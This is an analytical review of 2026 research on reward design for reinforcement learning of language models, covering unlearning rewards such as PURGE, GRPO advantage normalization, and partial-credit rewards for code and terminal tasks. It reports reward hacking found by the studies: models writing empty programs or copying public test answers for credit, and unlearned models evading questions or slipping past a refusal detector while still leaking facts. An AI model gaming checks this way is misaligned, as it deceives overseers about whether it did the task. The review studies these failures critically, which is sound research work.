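PURGE's main test was RWKU (Real World Knowledge Unlearning), a benchmark about famous people. It has fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions, and adversarial prompts designed to elicit what the model should have forgotten. The score is the share of the reference answer that reappears in the model's response in the same order, so a lower score means more forgetting. With Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion parameters), PURGE lowered the score from 0.483 to 0.428 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, from 0.523 to 0.422 on direct questions, and from 0.601 to 0.481 on adversarial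 prompts. An older method that trains directly against examples of unwanted text got all three scores below 0.37, but it used about 22 times as much text per person.

The PURGE paper describes its reward as minimal and sparse. It justifies this choice by noting that the check is deterministic and that training needs no separate reward model. It also says that sparsity "may slow optimization" and suggests that future work try richer rewards that are still verifiable.

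The paper's proofs do not account for that drawback. Its main theorem assumes that training keeps mixing in some of the original model's behavior, and guarantees only that, in the long run, the model is no more likely to use forbidden words than it was at the start. According to a corollary for GRPO, which leaves out the mixing, this probability shrinks by at least a fixed fraction with each update. Both proofs assume that an answer with a reward of 0 always becomes less likely. Under GRPO, this assumption fails when every answer in a group contains a forbidden word, because the rewards are then all equal and the group produces no update.

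### Three rewards from the same search

In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (July 2026), Zaradoukas and colleagues argue that verifiability is "orthogonal to sparsity" and that PURGE wrongly treats sparsity as a requirement for verifiability. Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci worked on both papers, so they are criticizing their own method. The criticism is too harsh, at least for the later version of the PURGE paper, which presents the binary reward as a design choice with drawbacks.

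The claim is sound even without that accusation. The new rewards are dense only in that they can take many values. Like the binary reward, they are given once, at the end of the answer.

Their formal account starts with a list of counts. If the forget list F has m terms, the search program returns

M(y; F) = (m₁, m₂, …, mₘ)

where mⱼ is the number of times term j occurs in the answer y. A reward is verifiable, in their definition, if it depends on the answer only through these counts, together with public side information such as a table of similarities between terms. They then write every such reward as

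reward = Γ(I)

The reward extracts the information component I from the counts, and the transformation Γ turns it into a number between 0 and 1. The component I corresponds to the observation, and Γ corresponds to the mapping.

They rank the possible observations by how much they record. Suppose an answer contains "Stephen King" three times and "Carrie" once:

| Observation | What it records | In this example |
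|---|---|---|
| Any match | Whether any forbidden term occurs | Yes |
| Count | Total number of matches | 4 |
| Identity | Number of matches for each term | "Stephen King" 3, "Carrie" 1 |
| Weighted | The same, with the importance of each term | As above, with a weight for each term |

Each observation can be computed from the one below it in the table, so by the data-processing inequality it can't carry more information about the answer than that one does. The last step differs from the others because it adds weights that are fixed before training and so carry no information about the answer. The weights reflect a judgment about which matches matter most.

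The paper tests three rewards. The binary reward is PURGE's, which gives 1 for no matches and 0 for any. The exponential reward uses the total count:

exponential reward = e^(−count/τ)

The constant τ sets how quickly the reward falls. At τ = 0.5, an answer with no matches gets 1, an answer with one match gets 0.135, and an answer with two gets 0.018.

The third reward takes its weights from PageRank, an algorithm best known for ranking web pages. A sentence encoder, which is a neural network that turns text into vectors, measures how similar the terms on the forget list are. Each term is linked to its most similar neighbors if the similarity passes a threshold. The weights π then solve

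π = αPᵀπ + (1 − α)e

where P holds the probabilities of moving from each term to its neighbors, e is 1 for the person's name and 0 for every other term, and α is 0.85. One can picture a walker who follows a link 85% of the time and otherwise jumps back to the name. A term's weight is the share of time the walker spends there, so *The Shining* gets a high weight for King and a loosely related term gets a low one. The reward subtracts the weights of all terms that occur:

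PageRank reward = 1 − (sum of the weights of the terms present), but never below 0

Two answers that each contain two matches get the same exponential reward. If one answer names two central works weighted 0.9 each and the other names two minor terms weighted 0.1 each, the PageRank reward is 0 for the first and 0.8 for the second.

The encoder is a learned model, but it is never used to judge answers. The reward is still verifiable because anyone with the finished table of weights can recompute it, even if nobody can explain exactly why the encoder rates two titles as similar.

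Zaradoukas and colleagues place the three rewards on successively higher levels of their ranking, but the PageRank formula doesn't fit that order. It depends only on whether each term occurs, so the total count can't be recovered from the reward, which is the same for an answer that names King once as for one that names him five times. The exponential reward distinguishes answers that the PageRank reward treats alike, and vice versa, so neither is simply more informative.

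The floor at 0 can discard even more. In one version of the weights, the name itself has a weight of 1, so every answer that names King gets 0 whatever else it contains, and a group of such answers again all get the same reward. The version that did best, PageRank-Softmax, converts the weights into shares that add up to 1, so the sum for an answer can't exceed 1 and the floor no longer matters.

### Four answers that all fail

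The case for grading is clearest when every answer in a group fails. Suppose four answers contain 1, 2, 3 and 5 forbidden terms:

| Matches | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Exponential reward, τ = 0.5 | Exponential advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.135 | +1.72 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.018 | −0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.0025 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.00005 | −0.70 |

The binary reward produces no update. The exponential reward makes the answer with one match more likely and the others less likely. But it mostly separates the best answer from the rest, and hardly distinguishes three matches from five. A gentler curve, with τ = 5, spreads the advantages out to +1.31, +0.42, −0.32 and −1.41.

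Under GRPO, removing one match from each answer leaves the exponential reward's advantages unchanged, because it multiplies all four rewards by e² and the normalization cancels that factor. Answers with 0, 1, 2 and 4 matches therefore get exactly the advantages in the table. The binary reward also provides a training signal in that group, giving the clean answer an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. The two rewards then train the model in nearly the same way, so the exponential one adds much less than it does when every answer fails.

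The rewards in the table average only 0.04, yet the advantages are as large as in any other group. *ViRA* (2026), a paper on training visual agents, proves that multiplying a group's rewards by a positive number or adding a constant leaves the GRPO advantages unchanged, and that the average squared advantage is 1 in every group whose rewards aren't all equal. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) shows how this can go wrong. In groups of failed attempts by language-model agents, a small extra reward with a deliberately low weight produced full-size advantages because the normalization canceled the weight.

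In unlearning, a trivial difference between two bad answers can therefore drive a full update. An answer may contain fewer forbidden terms because the policy retains less information about King, or only because the answer is shorter. The count doesn't distinguish these cases, so a policy can increase its reward by writing less.

### What happened in training

Zaradoukas and colleagues trained Phi-3-Mini to forget 20 famous people, in a separate run for each, with eight answers per prompt and up to 1,500 steps. They used τ = 0.5 for the exponential reward. These are the average forget scores at the end, where lower is better:

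| Reward | Fill in the blank | Questions | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.372 | 0.365 | 0.408 |
| Exponential | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.417 |
| PageRank-Softmax | 0.346 | 0.350 | 0.390 |

The model learned fastest with the PageRank-Softmax reward. After 100 steps, this reward had lowered the scores by an average of 25.2% from the untrained model, compared with 13.3% for the binary reward. By step 500 the reduction was 37.1%, which the binary reward matched only at step 1,500. PageRank-Softmax finished at 40.2%, so most of its early lead was gone by the end.

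The exponential reward, which uses a count instead of one bit, ended slightly worse than the binary reward on all three measures. This conflicts with the paper's abstract, according to which both new rewards consistently outperform the binary one.

None of the final differences is statistically reliable. The standard deviation across the 20 people ranges from 0.14 to 0.22, so each average has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.05, while the binary reward's average differs from the others by at most 0.026. Because every reward was tested on the same people, comparing results person by person could detect smaller differences, but the published tables give only averages and standard deviations.

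PageRank-Softmax also had an advantage because the team chose it from several ways of setting the weights, based on results for the same 20 people. Plain PageRank did worse than the binary reward on fill-in-the-blank sentences, scoring 0.397, but better on the other two measures. A version with evenly spaced weights matched the binary reward on two measures and did worse on the third. The lead at step 100 is large enough that selection probably doesn't explain all of it, but a fair test would use people who weren't used to choose the weights.

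Another problem with the percentages is that the untrained model's scores seem to come from a different set of people. RWKU adds up fluency scores over all the people tested. The trained models total about 132, or 6.6 per person. The untrained model totals 33.8, which gives a similar figure per person only if it covers five people. For the same untrained model, the PURGE paper lists a fluency total of 133.6 and a fill-in-the-blank score of 0.483, compared with 0.657 in the July baseline. If the July baseline comes from a subset, the reductions of 37% and 40% are unreliable. The scores in the table are unaffected because they compare the trained models directly.

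The training runs also provide little evidence about why PageRank-Softmax was faster. In the paper's terms, the main comparison changes both the observation and the mapping. The exponential reward counts matches instead of checking for any match, and it maps that count to a score with a curve instead of a threshold. PageRank-Softmax uses the identity of the terms, a set of weights and a straight line. Any of these could explain the difference.

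In a separate experiment, changing only the mapping clearly changed the results. The count stayed the same while τ took six values between 0.1 and 5. Forgetting was best at 0.5 and weak at 0.1, and from 1 upward it declined again on two of the three measures.

Zaradoukas and colleagues explain the weak result at τ = 0.1 by saying that so steep a curve is almost binary. That is true before normalization, since a single match already lowers the reward to 0.000045. After normalization, however, answers with 1, 2, 3 and 5 matches still get advantages of +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, so the group does produce an update. The explanation works better for groups in which every answer has at least two matches. PURGE adds about 0.00000001 to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and at τ = 0.1 the rewards in these groups are smaller than that constant, so the update nearly disappears.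 With 2, 3, 4 and 6 matches, the best answer's advantage is only about +0.14.

One of the discarded PageRank variants comes closest to isolating the effect of what the checker observes. It put all the weight on the highest-ranked term, so its reward had two values and the same timing as PURGE's, but depended on one term instead of the whole list. It scored 0.467 on fill-in-the-blank sentences, against 0.372 for the ordinary binary reward. That gap is almost three times the largest difference in the table, so what the checker looked for mattered more here than how finely it graded.

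### The convergence theorem

*Beyond Binary Rewards* also offers a theorem to explain why denser rewards should learn faster. If p is the chance that an answer contains no forbidden term, the number of training steps needed to reach a given level of forgetting is supposed to be proportional to

- 1/(p(1 − p)) for the binary reward,
- τ² for the exponential reward,
- a constant for the PageRank reward.

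All three also contain the same factor for task difficulty. The paper concludes from this that PageRank is fastest and binary slowest.

The proof sketch assumes that update size is proportional to the average absolute advantage, which is a reasonable rough guide. It then assumes that this average is proportional to √(p(1 − p)) for the binary reward, to the spread of the counts divided by τ for the exponential reward, and to the spread of the weighted penalties for PageRank.

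The binary estimate is right, and it agrees with Bay and Yearick's result that a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of its binary rewards. The other two estimates describe the rewards before GRPO divides them by their standard deviation. After that division, the average squared advantage in any mixed group is 1, so the average absolute advantage can't exceed 1, however widely the rewards are spread. Doubling all the PageRank penalties would double their spread but leave the update unchanged, as long as no reward hits the floor.

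The formulas also fit the paper's experiments badly. If the number of steps grows with τ², training at τ = 0.1 should be 25 times faster than at τ = 0.5, but τ = 0.1 gave weak forgetting even at the end. At τ = 0.5, the factor τ² is 0.25, so the exponential reward should be faster than PageRank unless the constants left out of the formulas reverse the order.

The paper further argues that graded rewards keep their signal late in training, when most answers are clean. But an answer with no matches gets 1 under all three rewards, so a group of clean answers is uniform under all of them. Grading can only help with groups in which every answer fails. For groups of eight, the share of uniform groups is:

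| Chance of a clean answer | Binary reward | Graded reward, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 43% | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 43% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 92% |

The last column assumes that failed answers never all get the same score. If so, a graded reward should help most at the start, when the policy still mentions the person in almost every answer, and lose its advantage as clean answers become common. The results for PageRank-Softmax fit this pattern, with a lead that shrinks from about 12 percentage points at step 100 to 3 at the end.

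In an independent study, *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) used PURGE's word lists and binary reward to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to forget ten people. Before training, nearly every answer named the person. Most runs with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models produced too few mixed groups to learn from, and trial runs with groups of 16 and 32 answers didn't solve the problem. Training worked after the team fine-tuned the models on example answers that shifted to a related general topic, such as martial arts for a question about Bruce Lee.

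Balbastre and colleagues also tried a reward with six possible values, based on a language model's judgment. Without the fine-tuning, it worked for only one of the ten people at 3 billion parameters and for none at 7 billion. This is probably because the reward was 0 for any answer that revealed information about the person, so the most common failures all got the same score. Extra values help only if they distinguish between answers that the policy produces. A count of forbidden terms might have done so, but the study didn't include one.

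### Does a missing word mean missing knowledge?

All three rewards in *Beyond Binary Rewards* verify that certain strings are absent from an answer, which does not show that the model has forgotten anything. The PURGE paper acknowledges that its reward works by "surface token suppression" and may only make knowledge harder to retrieve.

In one of the paper's own examples, the original model correctly named the singer Marie Osmond's debut single as "Paper Roses". After PURGE, it answered "Paper Rosie". A search for the correct title would find nothing, but the answer hardly suggests that the model has forgotten the song. In other cases the model gave a plainly wrong answer, such as naming Ernest Hemingway's *The Sun Also Rises* as King's first book.

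Balbastre and colleagues examined what models learn from the binary reward by having a separate language model label their answers to new questions. After fine-tuning and training, the two smallest models refused or avoided the question in about 98% and 99% of cases for the typical person. The 7-billion-parameter model usually gave an informative answer. Half of its answers still revealed facts specific to the person, but only 35% mentioned the person by name or alias, so it often conveyed the facts without using the forbidden words.

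To discourage refusals, they added a program that detects them. Some policies got around this too. When asked about Karl Marx, one model wrote several paragraphs about laws, ethical boundaries and its role as an assistant. The detector didn't count this as a refusal, although the model had avoided the question.

RWKU's scores don't distinguish these outcomes. Balbastre and colleagues compared four rewards, including one that directly rewarded refusal, on 3-billion-parameter models. All four lowered the forget score by 0.22 to 0.32, although the resulting models ranged from one that gave useful general answers to one that refused almost everything. The forget scores in *Beyond Binary Rewards* come from the same benchmark, so PageRank-Softmax's lower scores could reflect better forgetting or more evasion.

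A finer mapping from matches to reward can't fix this, because the exponential and PageRank rewards are computed from the same list of matches as the binary one. A paraphrase that the search misses earns full reward under all three. To catch it, the checker would have to observe something else, perhaps how similar the meanings are, and that usually requires a learned model as judge.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for a stricter use of the term "unlearning", applying it only when the resulting model is approximately indistinguishable from one trained without the data. They regard RWKU as a test of suppression because it has no such model for comparison. They also point out that a lower score isn't always better, since a model that had never seen the data might still answer some questions partly correctly, whereas a model that refuses everything would score close to zero.

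The TOFU benchmark does compare PURGE with a retrained model. It covers fictional authors, so the comparison model can be trained without any text about some of them. The main measure is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and the retrained one, so a value near 1 means that the test detects no difference. PURGE scored about 10⁻¹⁹, compared with 10⁻²² before unlearning. The best of the other methods reached only about 10⁻⁶, so the test is hard for all of them, but by this measure PURGE removed very little.

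*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) similarly finds that models' internal representations still contained the underlying knowledge after existing unlearning methods had suppressed the sensitive outputs. A checker that reads only the answer can't detect this, because a model that has lost a fact and one that still contains it but doesn't output it can produce the same text and earn the same reward.

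## Test suites for programs and terminal tasks: all or part of the credit

A test suite is a list of inputs for a program, each paired with the output that a correct program should produce. The checker runs the model's program on every input and compares its outputs with the expected ones. With eight tests, there are 256 possible combinations of passes and failures. Training usually reduces the result to one bit, which is 1 if the program passed every test and 0 if it failed any.

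Real test suites are longer, averaging 51 to 100 tests per problem in the five public collections of programming problems that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Beyond Binary*. When they trained a model with the all-or-nothing reward, every attempt received the same reward in typically 60% to 70% of the groups, so those groups produced no update. Unlike a mathematics answer checker, which usually makes one comparison, a test suite makes dozens, and the designer only has to decide how to score them.

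### Four ways to score the same tests

Suppose a problem has K tests, and let s₁ be 1 if the program passes the first test and 0 if it fails, and so on up to s_K. The usual reward is

all-or-nothing reward = 1 if every s is 1, and 0 otherwise

The obvious alternative is the fraction of tests that the program passes:

pass-rate reward = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)/K

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, trained models on programming contest problems with a reward that grows faster near the end:

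squared reward = (k*/K)²

Here k* is the number of tests the program passes before its first failure. A program that fails only the last of eight tests gets 0.77, while one that fails only the first gets 0, so the score depends on the order of the tests. The formula therefore changes the observation as well as the mapping (I and Γ in the notation of the unlearning papers). The checker can also stop at the first failure, which saves computing time.

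Wang and colleagues' method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight:

difficulty-weighted reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

The weights come from the group of programs that the model has just written. If ρ is the share of those programs that pass a test, the weight of the test is

w = e^(−2ρ) / N(ρ)

where N(ρ) estimates how many tests in the suite have about the same pass share. The numerator is 1 for a test that no program passes and 0.135 for a test that every program passes. Dividing by N(ρ) stops a large number of similar tests from outweighing a few unusual ones. VeRPO then combines this reward with an all-or-nothing reward.

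The first three rewards can be recomputed from the program and its tests. VeRPO's reward also requires the test results of the other programs in the group, so the same program can get different scores in different groups, but it doesn't require a learned judge.

### A reliable near miss and an unreliable success

The scoring formula can determine which of two approaches a model learns. Suppose a problem has eight tests. Approach A always produces a program that passes the first six and fails the last two. Approach B produces a fully correct program 60% of the time and a program that fails every test the other 40%.

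The table shows the average reward for each approach. The last two columns show the average GRPO advantage in a group of ten programs, five from each approach, where three of B's five are correct.

| Reward | A's average reward | B's average reward | A's average advantage | B's average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.21 | −0.21 |
| Squared | 0.56 | 0.60 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
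| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0.60 | −0.65 | +0.65 |

Training on the pass rate makes A more common, although A never solves the problem. The all-or-nothing reward strongly favors B, while squaring the pass rate favors B only slightly. If B succeeded half the time instead of 60%, or if A passed seven tests instead of six, A would earn more under the squared reward too. Raising the pass rate to a higher power brings the result closer to all-or-nothing.

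Partial credit may help when B almost never works. If B succeeds one time in a thousand, nearly every group scores zero under the all-or-nothing reward, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Rewarding the pass rate would at least produce updates, which would favor A. Whether that helps depends on why A fails. If the last two tests involve an empty list that one extra line of code would handle, a model that has learned A is close to a solution. If they involve inputs so large that A's method can't finish in time, getting better at A won't bring the model closer to a solution.

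### Many easy tests and a few hard ones

Wang and colleagues found that most tests in a typical suite are easy for the model from the start. They called a test easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. In 53% of the problems in the TACO collection, more than 90% of the tests were easy, and the figures for two other collections were 58% and 57%. They argue that this produces a "cardinality bias," in which easy tests influence training mainly because there are so many of them.

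They illustrate it with a suite of 100 easy tests, each of which 95% of programs pass, and 10 hard tests, each of which 20% pass. One program passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Another passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Reward | 90 easy, 0 hard | 50 easy, 5 hard |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO's weights | 0.13 | 0.41 |

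In the third row, a hard test has more than four times the weight of an easy one, but 40 extra easy tests still outweigh five hard ones. VeRPO divides by the number of similar tests, which reverses the order. The reversal is debatable in this example, because the program that now scores higher fails half of the tests that nearly every other program passes.

Wang and colleagues attribute the bias to the baseline, because easy tests make up most of the group's average reward and a program has to pass many of them to score above average. This explanation is slightly misleading, since a test that every program passes raises each reward and the average by the same amount and so doesn't change any program's advantage. VeRPO omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so a program's advantage is the sum of w(s − ρ) over all tests. An easy test therefore mostly affects the advantage of programs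 that fail it.

Their other example shows this effect. The suite has 100 easy tests and one hard test, with the same pass rates as before. A program passes the hard test and 90 of the easy ones. With weights based only on difficulty, it gains 0.54 for the hard test but loses 0.75 because it failed five more easy tests than the average program. Its advantage is −0.21, so training discourages a program that passed a test most others failed. With VeRPO's weights, its advantage is +0.53.

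### A controlled comparison of pass rate and all-or-nothing

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) tested whether rewarding models by pass rate makes them better at programming. They used three models: a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, Qwen3-4B, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning before it answers. The problems came from LeetCode, a site for practicing programming, and LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. They trained on 3,521 problems and held out 403 for testing.

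Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, or about 786,000 programs in total. Within each comparison, only the reward differed. For the DeepSeek-style model, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other programs in the group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

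They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs is correct. The table gives averages over the held-out problems, in percent.

| Model and algorithm | pass@1, all-or-nothing | pass@1, pass rate | pass@16, all-or-nothing | pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-style 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-style 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
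| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

With GRPO, the DeepSeek-style model clearly learned faster from the pass rate at first, but the all-or-nothing run caught up. With RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that while fully correct programs are scarce, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies small differences between partly correct ones.

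By the end of training, pass@1 was nearly the same in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points lower with the pass-rate reward in the fourth. Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four, by 1.7 to 2.3 points. On 403 problems, that is a difference of seven to nine problems, so no single comparison is strong evidence. All four also use the same test problems, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Still, the results give no sign that partial credit helps a model solve a wider range of problems.

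The model even learned to solve nearly the same problems under both rewards. Li and colleagues counted a problem as solved if at least one sampled program passed every test. On the training problems, the two versions of the DeepSeek-style model solved the same 2,650, failed the same 774, and differed on only 97. On the held-out problems, they solved the same 216 and failed the same 164. The all-or-nothing version alone solved 15 and the pass-rate version alone solved 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

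Li and colleagues tried two refinements with the same model. Giving harder tests more weight gave a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Using the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the all-or-nothing reward for the rest gave 40.6% and 57.8%. This switch was meant to keep the pass rate's early lead without its later disadvantage, but it ended level with using the all-or-nothing reward throughout.

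### Which way partial credit pushed the model

Li and colleagues ruled out one possible explanation, that the programs tended to pass or fail all tests together, which would make the pass rate almost binary. Among groups whose programs didn't all get the same score, 77.5% contained at least three different scores, and 47.2% of the programs in these groups scored strictly between 0 and 1.

Li and colleagues next tested whether the pass-rate updates moved the model toward correct programs. From an early stage of the pass-rate run, they took 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 programs passed every test. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a correct program for each. They then made one small training update using the model's own failed programs and measured whether the model had become more likely to write the correct one. On most problems, that probability barely changed. The all-or-nothing reward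 would have produced no update on these problems, so the pass rate added updates, but they generally did little to make the correct program more likely.

The correct program's probability rose noticeably when they added a rewritten version of it to the group. That is a weak comparison, because making a program more likely naturally makes a close paraphrase more likely too. Most problems also have many correct solutions, and the test shows only that the updates didn't lead toward the one DeepSeek-R1 wrote. They could still have brought the model closer to another.

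Individual programs make the explanation more convincing. One problem asks, for each cell of a grid, for the product of all the other cells modulo 12345. A program that computed one enormous product and divided it by each cell passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time. Another program used a better method but had a logical error and passed fewer tests. Scoring by pass rate therefore gave the second program less reward, even though it could be repaired and the first needed a different method.

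Li and colleagues measured how common this was by having DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and needed only a small fix, and as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, was too slow, or relied on tricks that happened to pass tests. Of the 392 problems, 318 had both kinds of program. In 36.5% of those, the best harmful program passed more tests than the best helpful one.

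This figure stayed fairly stable, between 28.8% and 37.4%, when they changed the instructions and also used GPT-5.4 as a judge. A related figure varied much more. The first judge found that 57% of the problems had both a harmful program with a positive advantage and a helpful one with a negative advantage, but GPT-5.4 found this in 22% to 27%. So the pass rate often ranks programs badly, but how often this produces conflicting updates depends a good deal on which judge labels the programs.

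### Two reports of large gains

Wang et al. and Fu et al. both report that partial credit raised final performance. Their experiments differ from those of Li et al. in several ways, and the details of their own comparisons explain part of the disagreement.

VeRPO's largest gain came in a setting where the model could write up to four programs per problem and saw the test results after each one. Each program got its own partial-credit score, so rewards also came more than once per rollout. Qwen3-8B solved 31.6% of problems from the contest site Codeforces when trained with standard GRPO and 40.4% when trained with VeRPO. The average gain over six benchmarks was 3.1 points. When the model had only one attempt in training and testing, the average gain was 1.3 points.

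Wang and colleagues also tested parts of the method separately in the setting with several attempts:

| Reward | Codeforces | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing, standard GRPO | 31.6 | 30.5 |
| Pass rate only | 29.4 | 29.6 |
| VeRPO's all-or-nothing part only | 34.7 | 30.6 |
| VeRPO's all-or-nothing part plus pass rate | 35.8 | 32.0 |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4 | 33.1 |

The pass rate alone did worse than all-or-nothing on both benchmarks, which agrees with Li and colleagues. VeRPO's all-or-nothing part does better than standard GRPO because it reduces the reward by 5% for each attempt and does not divide by the standard deviation. These changes, which don't involve partial credit, account for about 3 of the 8.8 points gained on Codeforces. Adding the plain pass rate brings about 1 more point, and replacing it with VeRPO's weights brings nearly 5.

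The two papers agree about the plain pass rate but differ about what careful weighting can do. Li and colleagues' weighted version didn't help, but their method differed from the other paper's. They fixed the weights before training, using the pass rates of three models, and didn't correct for the number of similar tests. They also used the weighted score as the only reward, without a separate reward for full success.

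RefineRL is harder to reconcile with their results. Fu and colleagues trained a newer version of Qwen3-4B with each of three rewards on the same data. The squared reward is (k*/K)², and the linear reward in the table is k*/K. The figures are percentages of problems solved in one attempt.

| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 55.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 64.2 | 55.4 |
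| Linear | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Squared | 70.4 | 61.6 |

The linear reward is close to a pass rate, yet it beat the all-or-nothing reward by more than 4 points on both sets. Fu and colleagues say that squaring helps because it discourages the model from settling for the easy early tests. Under GRPO, however, squaring can change the advantages only slightly. If three programs pass 2, 4 and 6 of 8 tests, their advantages are −1.22, 0 and +1.22 with the linear reward and −1.11, −0.20 and +1.31 with the squared one. The effect is larger when some programs pass every test, as in the example of approaches A and B.

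In the table, the model trained with the all-or-nothing reward barely improved on the untrained model. In Li and colleagues' runs, a model trained with the same kind of reward kept improving until it caught up with the one trained on the pass rate. Fu and colleagues used 256 programs per training step in groups of 8, while Li and colleagues used 1,024 in groups of 16, so more of Fu and colleagues' groups would have contained no correct program. If partial credit mainly speeds up early learning, the gap will be large when the all-or-nothing run has hardly started to learn. A longer run could test whether the gap closes.

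Two other differences may matter. In nearly half of their training prompts, Fu and colleagues gave the model an earlier program and asked for a better one, often with details of a failed test. Also, counting only the tests passed before the first failure may rank programs differently from counting every test passed. A program that passes scattered tests by luck can have a respectable pass rate, but it will usually fail an early test.

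A short training run is a less likely explanation for VeRPO's results, because its lead on Codeforces opened after about 80 steps and then grew, while standard GRPO leveled off. Neither paper's tables show how much results vary between repeated training runs, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

### Credit for a program that merely runs

Some designers go further and reward a program for running at all. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) tried this while teaching small models to program in languages with little training data, such as Fortran and OCaml. Its checker uses only a program's input and output, so the same tests work for any language.

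They tried giving partial credit to programs that ran without errors but printed the wrong answer, and to programs that passed only the public tests, which are the examples that come with a problem. In both cases, the models were very likely to learn to exploit the reward. Some wrote empty programs, which run without errors. Others copied the answers to the public tests into the program and called the result a "draft answer".

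A short calculation shows why this is so tempting. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt is correct, q the chance that it at least runs, and c the credit for running with a wrong answer. An honest attempt earns p + c(q − p) on average, while an empty program earns c every time. The empty program pays more whenever

c > p/(1 − q + p)

Before training, Qwen3-4B solved 0.09% of the Fortran training problems. If half of its programs ran, an empty program would earn more reward on average than a real attempt for any c above 0.0018. When success is rare, partial credit of this kind is most attractive, but even a tiny amount of it makes cheating the better choice.

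Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues returned to the all-or-nothing reward, and the model learned from it. Before training, only 158 of about 172,000 sampled programs passed all their tests, so at most 158 of about 5,400 groups of 32 would have contained a success. During one training pass through the problems, the model produced about 11,400 correct programs. The trained model solved 15% of a new set of contest problems in Fortran, up from roughly zero.

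So a model can sometimes learn from a binary reward even when it rarely succeeds. This may partly be because the model was failing at many problems for the same few reasons. It could already solve some of the problems in other languages, and what it learns about Fortran's syntax from one success applies to all the others. In OCaml, the share of programs with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35% after training, according to a language model that classified the errors. The training prompts for both languages also included advice on common mistakes, which should have made the first successes a little more frequent.

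### Terminal tasks

Terminal tasks are longer. A model may have to search hundreds of past changes to a program for the one that introduced a bug, fix the bug, rebuild the program and show that the fix works. A verifier then runs a set of assertions, each testing one requirement.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, published in September 2026, trained a model with 122 billion parameters on such tasks at the Chinese company Tencent. When they began training on their own collection of 15,000 tasks, the model rarely completed a whole task, so an all-or-nothing reward gave zero to almost everything. They switched to a reward based on the number of assertions P that the final state satisfies:

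reward = P/20

They call this a "dense process reward", but it is dense only in that the score can take many values. The model gets one score, at the end of an attempt that can run to more than 300 commands.

The number of satisfied assertions is divided by 20 for every task, however many assertions the task has. The median task has 4 assertions, about 90% of tasks have 20 or fewer, and the largest have about 35. Satisfying half of the assertions therefore earns 0.5 on a task with 20 but 0.1 on a task with 4. Yang and colleagues wanted this difference because they had designed harder tasks to have more assertions, each representing roughly the same amount of work.

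The choice between dividing by 20 and dividing by the task's own number of assertions matters because they used PPO, with one attempt per task and a second network to predict the score. With PPO, dividing by 20 gives tasks with many assertions larger differences in reward, and so more influence on training. With GRPO, the choice would make no difference, because the normalization within each task cancels any constant factor.

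As a side effect, completing a typical task gives little reward. Satisfying all the assertions in a task with 4 gives a reward of 0.2, the same as satisfying 4 of 20. If the report on the individual assertions is missing or unreadable, the reward falls back to 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, so completing such a task is rewarded five times as much as completing a typical task with a readable report.

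An earlier version of the reward treated completion differently. With T for the task's total number of assertions, and b equal to 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise, it was

reward = the larger of b and 0.4 × P/T

Partial success earned at most 0.4, and completion always earned 1. In the example with eight tests, approach A would earn 0.3 and approach B 0.6 on average. Under the final version, P/20, A would still earn 0.3 but B would earn only 0.24, so the reward again favors the approach that reliably falls just short.

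The main results come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that weren't used in training:

| Starting model | Reward | Training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | All-or-nothing | 14,601 public tasks | 43.8% | 47.2% |
| Fine-tuned model | P/20 | 37,484 generated tasks | 49.4% | 59.9% |
| Fine-tuned model | P/20 | 15,000 selected tasks | 49.4% | 64.0% |

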